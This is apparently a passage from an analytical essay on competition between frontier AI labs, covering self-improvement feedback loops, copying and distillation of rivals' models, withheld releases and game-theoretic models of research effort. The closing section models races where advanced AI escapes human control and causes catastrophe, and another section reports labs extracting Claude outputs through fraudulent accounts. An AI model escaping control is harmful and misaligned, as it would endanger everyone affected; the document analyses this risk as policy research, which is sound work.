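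Kokotajlo later wrote that the race was closer than he had realised. He still found the scenario's assumption reasonable, because he expected regression to the mean to give one company a lead of a couple of months again within a few years. That is a modest claim, since two-month leads have not been unusual since 2024. His prediction also does not depend on the feedback loop, which would affect only how much such a lead mattered once automation arrived.

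A lab's lead could be longer than it appears if the lab keeps its best models secret. Most of the researchers Transformer interviewed in 2025 believed the labs' best internal models were only one release ahead of the public ones. Secrecy makes it harder to raise money, because investors want to see a lab's best work. Davidson thought the incentive might shift toward secrecy once internal AI systems drove most of a lab's research. A lab that kept its best model to itself would also prevent followers from using it in their own research.

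### When improvements leak between labs

So far, each lab's loop has run by itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models what happens when labs also learn from each other. He starts with a single lab and a "reproduction number", which works much like the one for an infectious disease:

R = χa / σ.

Here, a is how much a gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that remains after testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. A small gain leads to a larger one in later cycles if R is above 1, but its effect dies away if R is below 1.

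More money or more chips can speed up research without changing R, so fast progress doesn't prove that the loop is self-amplifying. The length of a cycle also limits how fast gains can compound. If R is 2 and an improvement takes six months to produce better research, a small gain can at most double every six months, however much compute the lab has. The same limit applies to the capability gap between two labs on the same path.

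An improvement at one lab can raise productivity at another, which can then make improvements that help the first. Suppose that each gain at one of two similar labs leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large at the same lab and, through leaks, one 0.5 times as large at the other. Without leaks, each lab's successive gains would shrink and die out. With leaks, when both labs make the same gain, the next gain at each is 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 times as large, so progress at both accelerates. Any difference between their gains shrinks to 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 times its size at each step and soon disappears. Leaks can therefore start an acceleration and keep the labs close together while it lasts.

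Without leaks between labs, a strong loop widens the gap. If the internal figure is 1.2, for example, a difference in capability grows as fast as a shared gain. For two similar labs, the gap widens only if the internal figure exceeds the transfer by more than 1.

Burtsev runs three scenarios, each with three labs or blocs. In the table, AGI means broad human-level competence, and ASI means a level far beyond that.

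| Scenario | Sharing | Research effort | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed labs | Weak | 1.0 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem | Strong | 0.8 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | Uneven | 1.2 | 9.0 | 4.4 |

In Burtsev's scenario, the open ecosystem takes the least time to get from AGI to ASI, although it puts in the least effort. The gaps between the closed labs gradually widen, but this does not by itself support the compounding model, because Burtsev gives those labs loops of different strengths at the outset. The leading lab starts exactly at the threshold of 1 and the others start below it. The scenario illustrates how a stronger loop widens a lead, but does not explain why the leading lab would have one. Burtsev stresses that all the parameters are illustrative, so the years in the table are not forecasts.

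### How strong the loop is today

Nearly all the figures on how much AI speeds up AI research come from the labs themselves. OpenAI published some in *Research acceleration* in September 2026. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Fortune (2026). In June, agents were still doing less work than the human staff, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

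OpenAI announced that, by its own metrics, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks. People still choose what to work on, and Help Net Security reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human intervention.

A workday of agent effort may produce much less than a human workday. Even if the two were equally productive, research would not go four times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour's contribution to progress matches that share, multiplying labour by 4.1 raises total research effort by a factor of 4.1^(1/3), or about 1.6. Labs would also need more compute for experiments to reach a fourfold speedup.

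Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But more code isn't the same as more progress, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck.

Staff surveys are not much better evidence. Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, but Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of judging one's own productivity. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility of research speeding up a great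 deal before AI fully automates it.

Comparisons of research judgement are more informative. Anthropic compared its models' choices with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025, though this is also the company's own test. On AI research benchmarks, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they still fail most of the difficult debugging problems.

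Cunningham and colleagues use such figures to test whether the loop could keep accelerating without new chips or staff. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so each doubling of effort has gone with about one doubling of efficiency (an r of about 1). Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. For the loop to keep accelerating, those 4.5 points must double research effort again, which means raising it by about 15 percent per point.

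The actual gain seems smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not yet shown a clear benefit from AI coding tools. If research productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, it rose 9 percent per point. By this estimate, the loop is a little over half as strong as it would have to be.

The conclusion depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured well. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent per point, below the 9 percent gain. But if the real productivity gain was twofold, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the gain per point was only about 4 percent. The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising.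 In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration very loose and says that a long and rapid acceleration remains possible.

Capability data up to September 2026 show no sign of a self-reinforcing loop in AI research. The frontier's pace on the ECI has not clearly changed since September 2024, although coding agents became far more capable over that time. Either the productivity gains are smaller than lab staff believe, or research has become harder about as fast as AI has made researchers more productive. But a steady pace can't rule out a loop that has only just become strong enough to accelerate progress. In Burtsev's model, a loop slightly above that threshold is hard to tell apart from ordinary progress at first.

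These figures also come from frontier labs, and a race depends on how much followers gain from their own AI when they reach the same level. No lab has published data that would allow a comparison. The cost of agents is a reason to expect a difference. In August, the median OpenAI researcher who used coding agents used more than $600 worth a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000 worth a day. OpenAI's real costs are presumably lower, but the agents take up scarce chips. Their share of OpenAI's research compute rose 100-fold in six months, according to a company statement that Cunningham and colleagues quote. A follower with an equally good model and half the chips could not run as many agents without running fewer experiments.

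## Copying the leader

A lab that is behind can avoid repeating some of the leader's research by reading about it, hiring people who took part in it, and training on answers from the leader's models. Copying may explain why Chinese labs are only about seven months behind the American frontier, even though their shortage of compute alone would put them 17 to 22 months behind.

### How ideas get out

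The easiest thing to copy from a leading lab is the knowledge that something is possible. Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, a lab that tried the same idea risked wasting its compute. After the release, rivals knew the idea could work. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after the first one did.

Published papers give a follower some details of the leader's methods. Researchers also talk to people at other labs and take unpublished know-how with them when they change jobs. The follower rarely knows which details matter, so it still has to run experiments to turn them into a working system, and then do its own training run. Epoch AI points out that even a lab that understood a rival's new model on the day it came out would need perhaps three months to train a similar one, and the leader would keep improving in the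 meantime.

Others can quickly reimplement a system even when little about it is public. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several labs had reasoning models within months of the release of OpenAI's o1, and some used several times less training compute.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into eras that each began with a new kind of closed model. It measures how long open-weight models took to match an early closed model on tests typical of each era. For reasoning models this took 8.5 months, from OpenAI's o1-preview to an updated DeepSeek R1 in May 2025. In the current era of agents, which use tools to work through long tasks, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after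 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era, but a drop from 8.5 months to six is well short of half, and they chose where each era begins and which tests define it. They also say they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although the open model Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests. On the ECI, neither the Chinese lag nor the open-weight lag has fallen. New methods could be spreading faster without shortening those lags if the leaders also introduce new methods more often.

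Leading labs also learn from their poorer rivals. They read their papers and can study their open-weight models, and researchers move between OpenAI and smaller labs in both directions. Copying therefore narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If a trick doubles the efficiency of both, a tenfold difference in compute remains tenfold.

### The copying equation

Gan's model reduces all these channels to one number, the copying rate δ. As in the first section, the follower's speed is

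a + δG,

with a for its own research speed and G for the capability gap.

The idea dates to 1966, when Nelson and Phelps tried to explain in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* why better-educated farmers adopted new techniques sooner. In their first model, everyday practice stays a fixed number of years behind the best available knowledge, and the delay is shorter where people are better educated. They were dissatisfied with this model, partly because the delay was the same however much people stood to gain by catching up. In their second model, which is Gan's equation without the follower's own research, practice improves each year by a fixed share of its distance from the best knowledge.

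In the revised model, the follower also settles into a fixed lag if knowledge grows at a steady rate. It slows down as it catches up, because there is less left to copy, and speeds up when it falls behind, because there is more. Eventually it moves at the frontier's pace.

The same thing happens in Gan's equation. If the leader moves at a steady speed v, the gap changes each month by

v − a − δG.

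It stops changing when G = (v − a)/δ. Both labs then move at speed v, and dividing the gap by that speed gives the calendar lag:

settled lag = (1 − a/v) / δ.

The lag is longest, at 1/δ, for a follower that does no research of its own (a = 0). Gan's calibration puts the copying rate at 10.6 percent a month, so the lag can't settle above 9.4 months, however fast the leader moves. (The 13 percent in the first section came from a simpler version of the same scenario and gives a ceiling of 7.5 months.) The capability gap has no such ceiling and widens when the leader moves faster, but a wider gap also gives the follower more to copy, so the lag stays bounded.

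The ceiling of 1/δ months on the lag also holds when the leader is accelerating. The capability of a follower that only copies is a weighted average of the leader's past levels, which are on average 1/δ months old. If the leader has been accelerating, its recent gains pull this average up, so the lag is shorter than 1/δ. With a copying rate of 10.6 percent, the lag is 6.4 months if the leader's capability doubles every six months and 4.2 months if it doubles every two months. But the follower has less than a quarter of the leader's capability in the faster case, compared with almost half in the slower one.

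These numbers depend on the scale on which the copying rate is constant, even though measuring the lag doesn't. On a logarithmic scale, a capability that doubles every six months follows a straight line. If the follower closes 10.6 percent of the gap on that scale each month, its lag is 9.4 months instead of 6.4. Nobody knows which scale, if any, makes the copying rate constant.

The same lag can come from different mixtures of copying and independent research. The table compares three followers that are all seven months behind. In one column the leader doubles its speed while the follower's own research stays the same, and in the other the leader stops.

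| Share of progress from copying | Copying rate per month | Settled lag if the leader doubles its speed | Catch-up time if the leader stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.4% | 7.9 months | 14 months |
| 50% | 7.1% | 10.5 months | 9.7 months |
| 20% | 2.9% | 21 months | 7.8 months |

A leader has trouble pulling away from a follower that mostly copies it, but that follower is slow to catch up. A follower that relies on its own research catches up quickly if the leader stops, but falls far behind if only the leader speeds up. The gap takes a while to grow, since at a copying rate of 2.9 percent only half of the increase happens in the first two years. A self-improving leader would therefore gain the most time on rivals that couldn't see its work.

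### When the leader stops

The catch-up times in the table come from the first section's formula. With G₀ as the gap at the moment of the halt, the quantity G + a/δ starts at G₀ + a/δ and decays exponentially at the rate δ, and the follower draws level when only a/δ remains. That gives

T = ln(1 + u) / δ, with u = δG₀/a.

If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, its lag was G₀/(a + δG₀). Dividing the catch-up time by this lag gives

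(1 + u) · ln(1 + u) / u.

The ratio of catch-up time to lag is 1 for a follower that copies nothing and about 1.4 for one that gets half its progress from copying. It reaches 2 when about 80 percent of the follower's progress comes from copying, as in the first section's example of a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time.

In Gan's full model, which lets research accelerate, 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from copying. Gan derives both this figure and the copying rate of 10.6 percent from the AI Futures Project's scenario, not from measurements.

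The scenario allows a lag of four to eight months, so the ceiling on the lag is uncertain too. In the steady-speed version, with the catch-up time still at 12 months, a four-month lag implies a ceiling of just over four months and an eight-month lag implies one of almost 14 months.

Copying alone also can't put a follower ahead of the leader. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's full speed at the same capability and date. A leader that slows down stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. But its lead shrinks, so the follower would need less time to catch up if the leader later stopped.

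### Followers that are too far behind

In Gan's equation, a follower learns more the further behind it is. This is doubtful for a lab that lacks the staff or chips to use what it sees. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2005) allows for the same problem in countries.

Let L be the leader's level of technology and F the follower's. In the Nelson-Phelps model, copying adds c(L/F − 1) to the follower's growth rate, and this keeps rising as the follower falls further behind. Benhabib and Spiegel's alternative adds c(1 − F/L), which cannot exceed c. In their model, the follower keeps falling further behind if its own growth rate plus c is lower than the leader's growth rate.

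If a follower's own research gives it continuous growth of 20 percent a year and c is 100 percent a year, the two assumptions have very different consequences.

| Leader's growth rate per year | Lag if distance always helps copying | Lag if absorption is limited |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 months | 19 months |
| 200% | 6 months | Eventually grows by nearly 5 months a year |

If followers have a limited ability to absorb the leader's advances, their lag can keep growing when only the leader speeds up. This is one of the few ways a lead can compound while labs still copy each other.

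The evidence from countries favours limited absorption. In a draft of the chapter, Benhabib and Spiegel (2002) compared the productivity growth of 84 countries from 1960 to 1995. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to catch up with the United States. Of the 27 countries below this threshold, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. By 1995 the threshold had risen to 1.95 years, and only four countries in the sample were below it.

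Nobody has estimated a threshold of this kind for AI labs. Chinese labs have kept a fairly steady lag with much less compute, so the better ones are probably above it. Meta recovered from a lag of 19 months with Muse Spark, but Meta is rich, so its recovery is weak evidence that a small lab equally far behind could catch up. The threshold could also rise if new methods only work with more compute than followers can afford.

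### What distillation can transfer

To distill a leader's model, a follower needs to collect enough of the model's answers but doesn't need to know how the leader trained it. For reasoning models, these answers can include worked solutions as well as results.

The clearest public test uses DeepSeek's R1 as the teacher and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 as students. Epoch AI reports their scores on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition; MATH, an easier set of competition problems; and GPQA, a set of science questions. Size here means the number of parameters active at any one time.

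| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept about 90 percent of its teacher's score on AIME, while the smallest kept little more than a third. On MATH, even the smallest kept 86 percent. MATH scores alone would therefore suggest that distillation had transferred nearly everything. Distillation also cut the pretraining compute needed for a given score by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH, but only severalfold on GPQA.

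Broader comparisons suggest that distillation yields a several-fold saving. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on the saving from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the larger models they were distilled from. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time, but the mini models do much worse on some benchmarks, particularly those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

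Distillation doesn't need much data. About 4 billion tokens, or fragments of words, are enough to distill R1. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert considers that enough to make a meaningful difference to a model's post-training.

However, to reason well across many kinds of tasks, a model usually has to learn from its own trial and error as well as from a good collection of answers. The follower therefore also needs practice environments, enough chips to run them and ways to grade the results. These requirements may be one source of the absorption limit in Benhabib and Spiegel's model.

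### Accusations against Chinese labs

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to the three labs, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If this is right, a follower can start collecting a new frontier model's outputs almost immediately, though it still needs time to train on them.

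In a later report, Anthropic named at least seven Chinese labs and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). In September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

Outsiders can't check most of this. International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has independently published the server logs, account records or training data that would settle the matter, and that Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much they improved a model.

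Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found that distillation from American models had spread from universities into mainstream industry (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times). In one example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual training examples for a Qwen model.

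The dispute is mostly about how much distillation contributes. Anthropic claims that Chinese labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It also uses this claim to defend export controls, which would look less effective if the labs had made that progress on their own. Chinese industry sources give some of the credit to their own improvements in algorithms and model design, according to Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*. Both explanations are plausible, and a lab good at research will also get more out of the same copied answers.

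Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. The compute rule predicts a lag of 17 months for a tenfold gap. If distillation reduced the effective gap to 2.5-fold, the predicted lag would be about seven months, which matches the observed lag. Epoch AI doubts that leaked ideas help poor labs much more than rich ones. If MiniMax and Zhipu could simply copy finished methods, they would not need to use so much compute on experiments.

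### How quickly catching up gets cheaper

Another way to estimate the effect of copying is to measure how much less compute a lab needs to reach a capability that another lab already has. In December 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The paper estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025.

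For each of several score levels on the Artificial Analysis index, the analysis finds the first model to reach the score and the later models that reached it with less training compute than any before them. A line through these models gives the rate at which the required compute falls. The median rate across the levels is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is roughly 60-fold. MIRI's author expects the required compute to fall about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 200-fold.

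Earlier estimates are much lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three that imply roughly a three- or fourfold improvement a year. The earlier and later estimates don't all measure the same thing. A lab at the frontier has to find better methods itself, while a lab that is catching up can distill an existing model and knows that the goal is reachable. The cost of catching up can therefore fall faster than the frontier advances.

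We can turn these rates into lags. Suppose a follower has R times less training compute than the leader, both labs' compute grows at a continuous rate g, and the compute needed to match an existing capability falls at a continuous rate k. The follower gains from both trends while it waits, so its lag is

ln R / (g + k).

With compute growing fivefold a year, this gives:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed to catch up | Lag with a tenth of the compute | Lag with a twentieth |
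|---|---|---|
| None | 17 months | 22 months |
| 2-fold | 12 months | 16 months |
| 3-fold | 10 months | 13 months |
| 20-fold | 6 months | 8 months |
| 60-fold | 5 months | 6 months |
| 200-fold | 4 months | 5 months |

The 20-fold estimate would explain a seven-month lag for a lab with between a tenth and a twentieth of the leader's compute. But this agreement is not independent confirmation. MIRI's data include many of the models that were catching up, so a short lag and a high rate of improvement are partly the same observation.

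The estimate is also fragile. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the rates for individual score levels range from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. Critics suspected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which used a lot of compute for their capability, had inflated the result. Excluding both models lowers the weighted average to 44-fold but leaves the median at 16-fold. Later models may also be better tuned to the benchmarks. Many are reasoning models, which use more compute when they answer, so some of the compute may have moved from training to use.

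One critic nevertheless forecast that the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that all such estimates are very uncertain, and that relaxing some of their assumptions can change them nearly tenfold. It also suggests that most of the improvement may come from better data rather than better algorithms. That would make distillation more important, because a strong model's answers are a source of good training data.

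### Using the leader's model as a researcher

Distillation copies what a model can do. A follower could also use the leader's model in its own lab to write code or help with research. This weakens the argument that self-improvement will protect a lead.

Suppose a leader uses its first model to build a second and the second to build a third, and sells the public access to the third. A follower can rent the third model and use it to build a fourth. The follower might even overtake the leader this way, having spent far less on research because it never had to develop the first three models.

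The previous section assumed that a lab's research speed depends on its own AI. If a follower can rent a better model, its speed depends on the rented model instead. Suppose research speed doubles with every six months of the leader's progress, and a follower is six months behind but can rent the leader's models two months after the leader first has them. The rented model is then four months ahead of the follower's own, so with equal compute the follower moves 1.6 times as fast as the leader did at the same level. The lag shrinks until it is no longer than the two-month release delay.

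According to Infobae, Anthropic accuses Alibaba of using Claude to build internal training infrastructure and advance its research on model design, as well as to generate training data.

A leader can try to forbid followers from using its models to develop their own. OpenAI's services agreement generally prohibits customers from using its outputs to develop competing models. But contracts are hard to enforce against foreign companies with hidden accounts, and a request to fix training software can look much like ordinary programming. The leader could also limit how much work each customer may buy, which would hurt a follower more if useful research requires many agents. Even without a limit, the follower would have to pay customer prices for those agents.

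A follower that has the leader's model still lacks the leader's chips, experimental results and experienced staff. The argument also depends on the leader selling its best model. A leader might prefer to use that model internally and sell a weaker one, or sell only products made with its best model.

### Models the leader keeps back

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from public release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September but restricted its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group. Labs have safety reasons for such limits, but the limits also reduce what followers can copy.

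Suppose the leader releases each model h months after finishing it, and a follower can learn only from released models. The follower's settled lag behind the public frontier is still (1 − a/v)/δ, but because that frontier is h months old, its true lag is

(1 − a/v) / δ + h.

The time a follower needs to train a copy adds to its lag in the same way, except that outsiders can see that delay.

Cloutier and colleagues give a rough idea of h. They assume Mythos finished training in mid-February, which would mean Anthropic had it for 114 days before releasing Claude Fable 5 to customers in June. A follower that seemed seven months behind the public frontier, and released its own models without delay, would then have been almost 11 months behind. Long waits are not new, as OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after training it. Labs also spend some of this time making the trained model usable,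 so not all of it is extra lead.

A leader that waits longer and longer to release its models will appear to be slowing down. If its delay grows from one month to four over a year, its public models advance by only nine months of progress that year. Followers would seem to be catching up even while their true lag was growing.

Partial restrictions slow copying only in the fields they cover. Astra's public users can't collect the hacking answers that the model refuses to give, but they can still collect answers on mathematics and ordinary programming. Tests of the public version also understate OpenAI's lead in hacking. A follower could therefore be close behind in most subjects but much further behind in hacking.

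A lab can also sell its model but make it harder to distill. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent, according to International Business Times UK. Chinese labs then reportedly turned to GPT-6 Astra, whose defences they considered weaker. The account of this switch relies on anonymous sources, and neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot had confirmed it. If it is accurate, Anthropic's safeguards changed which model the Chinese labs copied more than they slowed those labs down.

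A lower copying rate widens the lag gradually. In Gan's full model, halving the rate immediately raises the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. The eventual effect is larger. If both labs keep their speeds, halving the rate doubles the settled lag, because the two are inversely proportional. If the rate were halved from 10.6 percent at a settled lag of six months, the follower would be about nine months behind after a year and would approach 12 months over the following years.

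## How leaders and laggards choose their effort

Each lab watches its rivals as it decides how much of its compute to devote to research and how much money to risk on buying more. Gaps tend to close if falling behind makes a lab try harder, but if it discourages the lab, a lead can compound even when the leader's research tools are no better than those its followers have when they reach the same level.

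### When a small lead ends the race

Economists first worked out how leaders and laggards choose their effort by studying patent races, where the first firm to make a discovery takes most of the reward. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows that even a tiny head start can make the other firm drop out. In their simplest model, a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with the time it has spent on research, and both firms would lose money if neither dropped out.

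Suppose two firms would start a month apart, and a firm can expect to break even against an active rival once it has 24 months of experience. The earlier firm would reach that point first and then have no reason to leave. The later firm, with 23 months of experience, would expect a loss and quit. Both can foresee this, so the later firm never starts.

The later firm might have won, since luck helps decide who makes the discovery. But it can never become the favourite, because it cannot gain experience faster than the leader. The result depends on that assumption, so Fudenberg and colleagues also model a two-stage race, in which a firm that is behind can leapfrog the leader by finishing the first stage early.

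For example, suppose two labs compete for a $100 billion prize that takes two breakthroughs to win. Research costs each lab $4.5 billion a month and gives it a 10 percent chance a month of making its next breakthrough. It makes sense for both to start. Once one lab makes the first breakthrough, the other drops out, because its one-in-four chance of winning is worth $25 billion and staying in would cost it about $34 billion on average.

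The trailing lab would stay in the race if research cost less than about $3.3 billion a month, or if second place were worth more than about $12 billion to a lab still competing when the leader won. Frontier AI looks more like these cases than like a patent race, because customers pay for models that aren't the best and first place often passes from one company to another. Small leads shouldn't drive rivals out under these conditions, and they haven't done so.

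Secrecy can also keep followers in the race. If firms learn about each other's research only after a delay, a follower can catch up before the leader responds. As the delay shrinks to zero, a tiny head start becomes decisive again.

### How discouragement widens a gap

Labs can also slow down without quitting. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) study a race in which firms can vary their effort and progress depends partly on luck. In their model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder when the gap is small. This result depends on there being a prize at the end of the race and on each firm seeing the other's progress.

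The two-breakthrough race shows why, with one change. Each lab now chooses its monthly chance of a breakthrough, x, and pays kx²/2 for it, so doubling the chance costs four times as much. The best choice is

x = (value after the breakthrough − value now) / k.

With the prize still at $100 billion, k set to $333 billion and no discounting, working backwards from the finish gives these choices:

| Position | Value of the position | Chance of a breakthrough per month | Spending per month |
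|---|---|---|---|
| Level, two breakthroughs to go | $26 billion | 10.8% | $1.9 billion |
| One breakthrough ahead | $62 billion | 11.4% | $2.2 billion |
| One breakthrough behind | $8 billion | 7.5% | $0.9 billion |
| Level, one breakthrough to go | $33 billion | 20% | $6.7 billion |

The lab that is behind spends less than half as much as the leader because it has less to gain from its next breakthrough. A breakthrough would only bring the follower level, which is worth another $25 billion to it, while the leader's next breakthrough would win the race, which is worth another $38 billion. At its reduced pace, the follower would need 13 months on average to make its first breakthrough, compared with nine at the pace both labs chose while they were level. The calendar lag therefore tends to grow, even though both labs have the same technology and budget constraints. If the follower does draw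 level, both labs spend more than three times as much as they did at the start.

### Which lab has more to gain

The AI race has no agreed finish line, and labs earn money along the way. Their incentives therefore depend on how much they earn in each position and how a successful project changes those positions. Suppose a lab one step ahead earns $7 billion a year and a lab one step behind earns $1 billion. Two labs that are level earn $2 billion each, because they undercut each other's prices.

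In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) assume that a firm must catch up before it can take the lead. Here, catching up gains the laggard only $1 billion a year, while taking the lead gains a level lab $5 billion. Labs therefore try hardest when they are level, and a lab that falls behind loses much of its motivation.

The leader's incentive is strongest if it can stop the laggard from drawing level, because that protects $5 billion a year of its income. *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (Budd, Harris and Vickers, 1993) finds that competition tends to move towards the state in which the two firms earn more in total, though other effects can outweigh this. In the example, they earn $8 billion together when one is ahead and $4 billion when they are level, so the leader's dominance tends to increase. If profits depended less on rank, this tendency would weaken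 or reverse.

The incentives change again if a laggard can jump straight into first place. A laggard that does so gains $6 billion a year, while a leader that improves its product mostly replaces its own sales. Josh Lerner's study of disk-drive makers, *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997), fits this case. The firm with the densest drive could take customers from the others, and firms that trailed the leader innovated more than the leader did.

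AI resembles disk drives in that business customers can switch products quickly and companies often overtake each other without a period of being level first. But the greater innovation by laggards in disk drives doesn't prove that they made more effort, since improving a drive may have been easier once the leader had shown what was possible. Disk drives also don't help to design their successors. If AI becomes a major research tool, an improvement will be worth more to the leader than the sales it brings, which gives the leader less reason to ease off.

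Meta and xAI have both spent heavily while behind. Meta kept investing after Llama 4 instead of giving up when it fell far behind, and it recovered much of the lost ground with Muse Spark. Meta can pay for research from its advertising business, so it may be able to bear costs that would drive out a smaller lab. xAI at first responded like the disk-drive makers, rushing to build its Colossus data centres, but it then gave up the first one to Anthropic, which is closer to a partial withdrawal. Both companies have unusually rich backers, so their cases can't show how laggards behave in general.

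### How many months effort can buy

A lab that tries harder can gain only so much time. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses the same 18-month takeoff as his paper on pauses, with compute doubling every six months and research speed rising with its square root. If x is the share of a lab's compute that goes to research, the lab finishes after T months, where

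2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x) · (2^1.5 − 1).

This gives 18 months at a 50 percent share and 22.1 months at 25 percent. The difference is only about four months because a slower lab reaches the later stages with more chips.

The same equation can describe a follower that enters the takeoff six months late. The 1 on the right becomes 2^(6/12), and if the follower has half the leader's compute, the last term grows by a factor of √2. Without any copying, the finishing order depends on the shares that the labs choose:

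| Leader's research share | Follower's research share | Result with equal compute | Result with half the leader's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Follower 2.4 months behind | Follower 6 months behind |
| 50% | 95% | Follower 0.5 months ahead | Follower 2.6 months behind |
| 25% | 50% | Follower 1.7 months ahead | Follower 1.9 months behind |
| 25% | 95% | Follower 4.7 months ahead | Follower 1.5 months ahead |

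The share of compute a lab spends on research can decide a close race, but raising it does little to make up for having much less compute. A leader whose rival has equal compute can lose a six-month lead by halving its research share. With twice the rival's compute, it can halve that share and keep its lead unless the rival puts almost all its compute into research. A rival that did this would have almost no compute left for customers, so it would need investors or a parent company to fund it through the takeoff.

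### Racing when a disaster would hurt everyone

The patent models leave out a reason to slow down that AI labs often mention. If advanced AI escapes human control, the lab that built it and its rivals may all lose everything.

Gan models three identical labs that share this danger. Each lab chooses a constant research share and competes for a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds of winning against a rival by 2.5. But each lab's choice can reduce only its own third of the total danger.

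Gan calculates how much a month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard to be worthwhile. A cumulative hazard of 0.01 is roughly a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. If the industry sets one speed for everyone, the required reduction is only 0.0025, the monthly discount rate. A lab choosing alone needs three times that reduction, 0.0075, because it counts only a third of the benefit. Competition for the prize adds another 0.075, so a racing lab won't wait a month unless doing so reduces the hazard by about 0.083.

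In Gan's main calibration, the racing labs finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would put only 0.06 percent of their compute into research, the takeoff would last 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 percent.

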